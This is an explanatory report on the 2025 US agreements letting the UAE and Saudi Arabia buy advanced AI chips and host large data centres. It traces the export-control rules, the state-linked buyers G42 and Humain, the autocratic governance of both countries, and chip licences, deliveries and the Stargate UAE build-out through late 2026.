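# The 2025 Gulf AI chip deals and the concentration of computing power in autocracies

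## What are the deals about, and who are the parties?

In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and host very large data centres with American companies. Critics say the agreements give a source of power to rulers whom voters cannot remove. Defenders say they tie two rich countries to the United States, keep China out, and draw on energy and money that AI needs.

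### Chips, models and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Researchers began training AI systems on GPUs in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and people in the industry still use "GPU" or "accelerator" for any AI chip. The best-known designs come from the American company Nvidia. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing capacity these chips supply.

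A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, uses compute at two stages. During training, the chips process a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Training takes more compute than any other part of developing a model. Afterwards, the developer runs the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service runs many copies of the model at once, and the total can be very large. A big data centre can often do either job, so one in Abu Dhabi might serve customers of an American model or train a new one.

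In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that large-scale AI training and deployment often take thousands of specialised chips, wired together in one data centre. Developers have a reason to keep building larger clusters because general performance has improved predictably as they applied more compute. They also explain why governments that want influence over AI try to control the hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count, and very few companies can make them. But Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI this way, since whoever controls the supply of chips gains power over everyone who needs them.

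The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, uses about 700 watts at full load, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, one megawatt runs about 700 H100s and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) about 700,000. Newer chips draw more power each and do more work per watt, so a megawatt figure gives the size of a site but only a rough idea of its computing power. It is still a more lasting measure than a chip count, because operators replace chips every few years but keep the power connection.

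### How the Gulf came under American chip licensing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US president regulate exports of sensitive technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the process in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export one, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to someone else within a foreign country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the applications.

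A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. Approval depends heavily on the review policy, which may set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

BIS first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, aimed at China. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the government had also told it to obtain licences for some A100 and H100 chips bound for certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips*. Nvidia did not name the countries.

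In October, a general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), then extended the licence requirement to countries that the United States already listed over national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo, unless they were also on a list of close partners. Mondaq's list of the affected countries includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar.

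The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave diversion as its reason for extending the licensing rules to more countries. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. The BIS press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cited reports that countries of concern had used third countries to obtain or access restricted items. The stated reason for including the Gulf was therefore that China might get chips through it, not what Gulf governments might do with the chips themselves.

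On paper, BIS would presume approval outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. In practice, the process was slower. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, recount that the Biden administration took months to help broker a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The administration never reached a broader agreement with the UAE government, and both Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for licences.

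### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap on purchases, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

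BIS expressed the ceiling in "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, the figure that most accounts of the rule mention.

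The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out several ways around the ceiling, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add detail on small orders and the limits for American cloud companies. The power figures below assume about 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
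| Small orders, no licence needed | about 1,700 chips per company per year | 2.4 MW |
| Ordinary national ceiling | 50,000 chips | 70 MW |
| Ceiling after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips | 140 MW |
| Approved company from the middle group | 320,000 chips over two years | 450 MW |
| Approved cloud company from the US or a close ally | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one such country | depends on the company |

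G42 could have applied for the 320,000-chip route, which required verifiable commitments on physical and computer security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it also required a promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through large-scale surveillance. This promise went beyond the concern about diversion that had led to licensing requirements for the Gulf in 2023.

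The rule would have limited even the approved companies. It barred the very largest clusters from much of the world, with a size threshold that would rise each year, and required American cloud companies to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models, except those published openly. Its designers wanted the most powerful systems to stay in the United States and a small circle of allies while ordinary trade continued elsewhere. The data-centre campus that the UAE and the United States announced in May 2025 has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about seventy times the power needed to run the chips allowed under the ordinary national ceiling.

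Few people defended the rule as written. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that it left too many friendly countries out of the top group, including Israel, Poland and Switzerland, and that its limits for India were too tight. But they wanted to keep the tiers. They warned that dropping controls on everyone but China and the other embargoed states would speed the move of a strategic technology to countries that do not share American interests, including the Gulf states. They thought Washington could bargain with the Gulf states by requiring them to give up their investments in Chinese AI and chipmaking in return for chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) was open to changing the rule to let small quantities of chips through easily, but advised keeping something like the caps for countries able to overtake the United States, naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

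On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. President Trump was in Riyadh that day. BIS justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also issued guidance that day on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and how to protect supply chains against diversion.

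Despite the word "rescission" in the headline, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of a new regulation on remote access to chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

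Gulf buyers were still subject to licensing after the announcement. With the Diffusion Rule set aside, the 2023 requirement still applied to about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and in May 2025 these included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The ceiling disappeared, along with the published conditions for exceeding it, so Gulf buyers had to negotiate how many chips they could have and what they would promise in return.

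### The buyers and the families behind them

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and owns subsidiaries in fields from spacecraft to a national genomics project. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. He is a brother of the UAE's president. G42 also has outside investors. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. G42's earlier promise to divest from the Chinese company Huawei had made the investment possible.

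G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI companies, chips and data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it as well. MGX has bought stakes in American AI developers, including OpenAI. It may also become a route for hardware into the UAE. In a July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS stated that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE.

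Control is more direct in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the king's son, chairs the Public Investment Fund, the state's sovereign wealth fund, which managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2024. On 12 May 2025, the day before BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, he launched Humain, which he also chairs. It is a state-owned company under the fund, set up to build data centres and develop AI models.

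These bodies are companies and funds with boards, staff and, in G42's case, a significant foreign shareholder. Still, an American licence for G42 goes to a firm chaired by the UAE's senior security official, and one for Humain goes to a firm chaired by the man who runs the Saudi government.

### How the two states are governed

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form a Federal Supreme Council, which chooses the president from its members. It has always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed has been both ruler of Abu Dhabi and president since 2022. A 40-member Federal National Council advises on legislation. The rulers appoint half of its members and decide which citizens may vote for the other half. The law allows no political parties.

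Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. Its Basic Law of 1992 reserves the throne for descendants of the founding king, Abdulaziz. King Salman has reigned since 2015, but Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince since 2017 and prime minister since 2022, runs the government from day to day. The king appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Assembly, which can propose laws but cannot enact them. Political parties are illegal, and Saudis have never voted for a national legislature.

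An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries with the help of several thousand experts, calls an autocracy "electoral" if it holds multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, and "closed" if it holds no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. V-Dem's 2025 report, which covers 2024, classifies the UAE and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies. Both score around 0.1 or lower on its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1.

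Freedom House, an American organisation, awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Its 2025 edition, which also covers 2024, gave the UAE 18 points and Saudi Arabia 9, and rated both "Not Free". Only 5 of the UAE's points and 1 of Saudi Arabia's were for political rights. The UAE's higher score therefore partly reflects greater freedom in daily life, such as in choosing work, travelling or running a business. The critics' concern is whether citizens can vote their rulers out. V-Dem's classes measure that more directly, and both countries are in the same class.

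## What was agreed in May 2025?

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE from 13 to 16 May 2025. The terms of the deals came out over about two weeks in government press releases, company announcements and news stories, and no single document contains them all. The most widely repeated number, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, comes only from unnamed sources. The American and Emirati governments published the planned size of the data centres in Abu Dhabi. Nearly all the information about chips for Saudi Arabia came from the companies selling them.

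### The US–UAE agreement

On 15 May the two governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi as both presidents watched, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*.

The joint statement, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four paragraphs long. The United States agreed to "facilitate" closer cooperation, including a 1 GW data centre within a planned 5 GW cluster that would meet American security standards. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to form a working group within 30 days to carry out the plan. The statement does not include a number of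 chips, an opening date or a penalty for either side.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles and operate it with several American companies. Its main users would be American hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that run very large cloud data centres. From Abu Dhabi they could serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area where nearly half the world's people live.

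Commerce reserved the computing capacity for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" but did not say who would approve the providers or whether G42's own cloud business could qualify. Lutnick said in the same release that American companies would operate the data centres, which suggests that the approved providers would also be American, though the wording does not require it.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, contains the UAE's main promise in return, which appeared in neither text. The UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Taken literally, this would oblige the UAE to match a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi by funding another 5 GW in the United States.

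The wording leaves several questions open. A minority stake is an investment, but the White House did not say whether a fund that owns a tenth of a data centre could count all of its capacity. It set no deadline, so the Emirati sites could open years before the American ones. It also did not say whether existing projects count. G42 already had two American sites at the time, a 10 MW data centre in Texas and a 70 MW campus in New York State, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The two sites together come to less than 2% of 5 GW.

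A stricter draft had circulated hours earlier. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that it required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE (carried by Malay Mail, 2025). Under the published wording, any Emirati investor can meet the obligation, and can do so by paying for a data centre that someone else builds.

The White House presented the promise as part of a larger pledge the UAE made in March 2025, a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework covering AI, chips, energy and manufacturing. According to the fact sheet, all Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023 came to $35 billion, a fortieth of the pledge.

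The UAE committed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The US Commerce Department added that the two countries would strengthen "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its chips. The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave the fullest description two weeks later, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). The statement described a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which Emirati organisations approved to acquire controlled American technology would have to follow physical and cybersecurity rules, undergo regular audits and outside checks, and accept active oversight by both governments.

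These mostly named topics on which officials still had to write rules. One Reuters source said a working group would settle the security requirements later. In October, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still described the detailed conditions and how they would be enforced as unresolved.

### The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year

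Two days before the signing, Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering an annual import quota for the UAE. Unnamed sources said the country could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips on the market each year until 2027, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. On 15 May, two sources gave Reuters the same number and split, and said the arrangement would last at least through 2027 and might continue until 2030.

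The total depends heavily on the end date. The figures below include every year from 2025 in full. They are based on an assumed power draw of roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, which is about right for Nvidia's GB300.

| Last year of the quota | Chips for G42 | Chips for US companies | Total | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 3 GW |
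| 2030 | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 3 million | 6 GW |

A quota lasting until 2030 would therefore more than fill the 5 GW campus, so the reported number is at least consistent with the campus's published size.

Bloomberg's sources also said that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older chip. That is around four times what they said G42 could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule, which is consistent with the rule's most generous route for a company like G42, a limit of 320,000 H100s over two years. The H100 total also implies that the sources counted each new chip as three to five H100s.

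Under the Diffusion Rule's performance ceiling, a country that bought faster chips could buy fewer of them. A quota of 500,000 chips a year limits only the number of chips, so the computing power it allows rises with each new generation. One of Reuters' sources said a working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip. As of May 2025, the term could cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the more powerful Rubin chips due to follow them.

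None of this appeared in the government announcements. After the signing, Reuters reported in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* (carried by KSL) that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention giving the UAE greater access to advanced chips. Both news agencies had described a draft that could still change, and one of Reuters' sources said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day.

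Negotiators probably had a draft with these numbers, since two agencies reported the same quantity and split. It is unclear whether the signed agreement kept them, because none of the announcements reproduces its full text. Patel and colleagues, writing the day after the signing, called the quota "guaranteed", which goes well beyond the evidence. American officials later confirmed that the agreement involved chips. In March 2026 the State Department restated a commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips" on condition of demonstrable security compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). That wording gives no quantity.

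### Stargate UAE

On 22 May, a week after the signing, six companies announced the first project for the campus. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster named after the American data-centre programme that OpenAI had launched in January with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to the companies' joint release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank Group, 2025), G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, and Cisco would supply networking and security equipment. SoftBank was also a partner, but the release did not state its task. The partners expected the first 200 MW to start running in 2026.

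At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 MW would run about 100,000 GB300s and the full gigawatt about 500,000. Chavez's figure of 100,000 chips for the full gigawatt fits the first 200 MW much better, because a gigawatt would supply each of those chips with 10 kilowatts, about five times what it needs.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments": the cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. This applies the matching promise to one project, though OpenAI did not say how much would be invested in the American sites. It is also unclear how much of the money would be new, because the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had been among the backers of the American Stargate since January.

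The partners described the cluster's purpose somewhat differently from the US government. The Commerce Department had emphasised American cloud companies serving customers across a wide region. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the joint release that the platform would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI said that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and would use its tools in government, energy, healthcare and education. It announced the partnership as the first under OpenAI for Countries, a programme it described as "rooted in democratic values", though the UAE is an autocracy.

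### Saudi Arabia's company deals

Saudi Arabia's AI agreements centred on Humain, a company launched the day before Trump arrived. According to the Public Investment Fund's announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the company would bring together the country's data-centre projects, buy hardware, sell cloud services and develop Arabic language models. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, hoped to have 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD and Amazon to cash in on Saudi Arabia's AI hub* (2025).

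The largest chip announcement came on 13 May, when Nvidia and Humain said they would build data centres over five years with a capacity of up to 500 MW, running several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced chips (Nvidia, 2025). The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, which needs about 36 MW, or 7% of the full planned capacity. In a second release that day, Nvidia announced up to 5,000 Blackwell chips for the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, to run a national AI facility and "smart city solutions" (Nvidia, 2025).

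Humain made a similar agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. The two companies would invest up to $10 billion to deploy another 500 MW over five years (AMD, 2025). The plan covered a network of computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States", so some of the capacity might be outside Saudi Arabia. The companies did not publish how they would divide the cost or the sites. In November, AMD, Cisco and Humain expanded the plan into a joint venture for up to 1 GW by 2030 (AMD, 2025).

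Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), agreed with Humain to create an "AI Zone" with its own AI servers. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* says the two companies planned to invest more than $5 billion, on top of the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on ordinary cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia. Chavez notes that the companies did not disclose how much each would pay. Six months later, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025) still called the $5 billion a "joint plan". Humain also signed what Patel and colleagues describe as a non-binding memorandum with the chip designer Qualcomm.

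The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States. The deals it lists, which the White House called only a selection, add up to about $283 billion. Half of that is Saudi Arabia's purchase of $142 billion in American weapons and military services, which is not an investment. Another $80 billion is technology spending in both countries by five American companies and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer.

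The clearest commitment to American AI infrastructure is DataVolt's plan to spend $20 billion on data centres and energy in the United States. The stock of Saudi direct investment there was $9.5 billion in 2023, so this plan alone would be about twice that amount. The fact sheet does not mention Humain or any sale of Nvidia chips.

### How the two arrangements differ

In the UAE, the US and Emirati governments first agreed on a site, users and some security principles, and companies then announced a project within that framework. In Saudi Arabia, American companies made agreements with a state-owned buyer, and the US government's formal role was to decide on export licences. In October 2025, Chavez still found no US–Saudi equivalent of the Acceleration Partnership and no published security agreement for either the Amazon or the Nvidia deal. Oversight of the Saudi deals depended on ordinary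 export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' own compliance departments.

The plans also differed in who would run the machines. OpenAI and Oracle would operate Stargate UAE, and AWS would operate the cloud services in its Saudi zone. Chavez expected Humain to own and operate all of its Nvidia facilities. So the deal with the fewest published American conditions would also give a state company direct control of a large number of chips. Its 500 MW would run about 250,000 GB300s, similar to the 300,000 chips that G42 might reportedly get by the end of 2027.

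The Saudi sales were less settled than some coverage suggested. Saudi buyers still needed licences, although SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia and AMD had received approval to ship. Chavez found that, five months later, nobody had disclosed a licence for the first 18,000 chips.

### Which promises bind anyone

Based on the public record, very few of the May 2025 agreements appear to be legally binding. The Acceleration Partnership is a political commitment between two governments. It does not oblige the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve any particular shipment, and the UAE cannot go to court to demand approval. The Stargate UAE partners signed a memorandum of understanding, according to a Cisco statement quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Companies generally use these memoranda to record their intentions before negotiating contracts.

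Nvidia and AMD both included the standard warning to investors that their statements about the future might not come true, and AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the reasons. Binding purchase contracts may underlie these announcements, but the companies did not publish any.

The agreement's promises can still matter even if they are not enforceable. The UAE has a reason to invest in American data centres because Washington can withhold licences if it does not. The framework also influenced later regulation. When BIS eased export rules for approved Emirati entities in July 2026, it linked the change to the May 2025 agreement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Export law is binding regardless of what anyone announced, and a company that ships controlled chips without a licence, or breaks the conditions of one, faces penalties.

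| Who promised what to whom | Where the promise comes from | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US to UAE: support for a 1 GW data centre in a 5 GW campus | Government statement | Politically; chips still need licences |
| UAE to US: funding for US data centres as large and powerful as its own | Government fact sheet | No published deadline or penalty |
| UAE to US: protection against diversion and closer security rules | Government statements | Through the conditions of each licence |
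| US to UAE: 500,000 chips a year, one fifth for G42 | Unnamed sources | No public evidence that it was adopted |
| Six companies to one another: Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Company announcements | Memorandum of understanding |
| Nvidia and Humain to each other: up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Company announcement | Contract terms unpublished; chips need licences |
| AMD and Humain to each other: up to $10 billion for 500 MW | Company announcement | Contract terms unpublished; chips need licences |
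| Amazon and Humain to each other: more than $5 billion for an AI Zone | Company announcement | Described as a plan |
| Saudi Arabia to US: $600 billion of investment | Government fact sheet | No published deadline or penalty |

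## How much has been licensed, delivered and built since?

By early December 2026 the United States had cleared Gulf buyers to import far more AI chips than anyone had publicly shown to be running there. G42 could buy them without a licence, at least until April 2027, but no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus had opened. Humain had permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s and was due to start installing the first 6,000 or so chips from a new order.

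News coverage often treats four stages as one. A government or company announces a capacity or a number of chips. BIS then licenses the export or removes the licence requirement. The seller delivers the chips, and the operator installs them and makes them available to users. Construction happens in parallel, so a finished hall can stand empty for lack of chips or customers. Less public evidence exists for each successive stage, because governments like to publicise agreements, while BIS keeps most individual licences confidential and operators rarely say how many chips they have installed.

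### The first licences

Some advanced chips were in the UAE before the May 2025 deals. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 megawatt UAE data center expansion*, American licences had allowed Microsoft to place the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there by the time of the late 2025 announcement. A GB300 does roughly eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the A100, a 2020 chip, so Microsoft's chips there were equivalent to fewer than 3,000 GB300s.

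The first licences after the May agreement came in autumn 2025 and covered American companies' projects in the UAE. Microsoft said its licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as GB300s, which comes to about 7,500 chips. G42 had to wait for licences, although it was already building the Stargate UAE data centre. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* reported in October that the first part of the site was on schedule, but that the American rules for exporting chips to it were still undefined.

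On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each approval covers about 70 MW. G42's chips would fill a little over a third of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Humain's approval covers nearly twice the 18,000 chips planned for its first Nvidia supercomputer. A month earlier, nobody had disclosed a licence for that supercomputer.

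These were upper limits, and neither company had to buy that much. Commerce stated them in GB300 equivalents, so they appear to limit computing power, unlike the reported UAE quota.

### The first deliveries to the UAE

On 9 May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told a technology conference that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE and more were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He spoke almost a year after the agreement and nearly six months after G42's licence. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* repeats the statement and identifies the chips as Nvidia's, but gives no quantity, model or buyer.

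The ambassador probably meant the first shipment under the 2025 partnership, and perhaps the first to G42, since Microsoft already had thousands of advanced chips in the country. The announcement shows when deliveries began but not how large they were, because a "batch" could be a few hundred chips or tens of thousands.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

Two months later BIS changed the UAE's status under American export law. The rule took effect the day BIS released it, without public comment, which the law does not require for export controls. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's own export controls, its investment in the United States and its military cooperation, including its part in the American campaign against Iran.

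BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which help determine what each country can receive without a licence. The UAE had been in D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for concerns about missile technology. Only D:4 mattered for AI chips. The most advanced chips formally need a licence for every destination, but BIS enforces this mainly for the countries covered by the 2023 rule, which include those in D:4.

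The July rule changed the UAE's treatment in four steps:

1. BIS took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5, a group of close partners. By itself, this would have ended the enforced licence requirement for nearly every buyer in the country.
2. BIS then wrote the UAE back into the chip controls by name, so that a licence remained the default there.
3. It created a list of approved recipients that do not need a licence for AI chips. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.
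4. It set up a procedure for adding more companies.

Ordinary companies in European A:5 countries can generally import the chips freely, but those in Dubai cannot, even though the UAE is in the same country group. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* therefore overstates the UAE's access when it describes the result as the same access to chips that European countries have.

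| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Only if BIS approves them by name | Not applicable |
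| All other companies | Only if BIS approves them by name | Not applicable |

The approval of government agencies goes well beyond what Washington announced in May 2025, when the Commerce Department reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The Emirati armed forces can now import advanced AI chips directly, and the rule sets no end date or limit on quantity. G42 and Core42 can import only the chips, but the agencies and the American companies can also use a broader exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military goods and security equipment such as thermal cameras for data centres.

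BIS gave G42 and Core42 about nine months, until 6 April 2027, to become "U.S. companies". According to its explanation of the rule, they must apply to stay on the list if they miss that deadline. Under a note to the list itself, however, the approval expires that day unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS did not define what would make G42 an American company, which leaves unclear who would hold the chips. G42's present owners could quickly register a parent company in Delaware and keep control, but they would lose it if they had to sell control to American shareholders.

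Until then, the ceiling from November 2025 hardly matters for G42, because it can buy any number of chips without a licence. The list also sets no security conditions specific to G42, as BIS had done in individual licences. G42 may still be bound by commitments to Washington in the unpublished parts of the May agreement, but BIS's main leverage under export law is now its power to remove the company from the list or let its approval lapse.

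A good deal of trade still needs a licence. Sellers need one to supply any unlisted company, including American ones such as Anthropic. An approved recipient needs one to transfer its chips to an unapproved company inside the UAE. MGX still needs licences, though it has been promised favourable review. Older controls on dangerous end uses and particular end users apply to everyone, listed or not, and a separate rule of November 2026 covers remote access.

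A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review licence applications, have no stated role in this procedure. BIS expected the whole rule to save about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

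### Is Stargate UAE running?

According to the most recent detailed accounts, from October 2026, the first 200 MW was nearly finished but not yet open. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that it had opened.

Construction moved quickly at first. In December 2025 Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak said more than 5,000 workers were on the Stargate UAE site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Two months later the contractor ALEC said the buildings were up and the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*).

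Al Mubarak had promised the 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that by early September the developer, the G42 company Khazna, was promising it for the fourth. A delay of about three months is modest for a project of this size, particularly in a country that Iran had been attacking since the spring. Opening by the end of December would still meet the original target of opening in 2026.

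Emirati officials have sometimes given a much larger figure. In June, they said a first phase of 500 MW would open before the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and the embassy's website gives the same number. Khazna's figure of 200 MW is more reliable because Khazna is building the site and ALEC gives the same figure. The officials may also have been counting other projects, but even adding Microsoft's planned 200 MW in the UAE would bring the total to only 400 MW.

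In October a manager at a state AI company said that work had "never stopped" during the war, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost complete. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (27 October 2026) still expected the 200 MW that year but said it was unclear how far the work had got.

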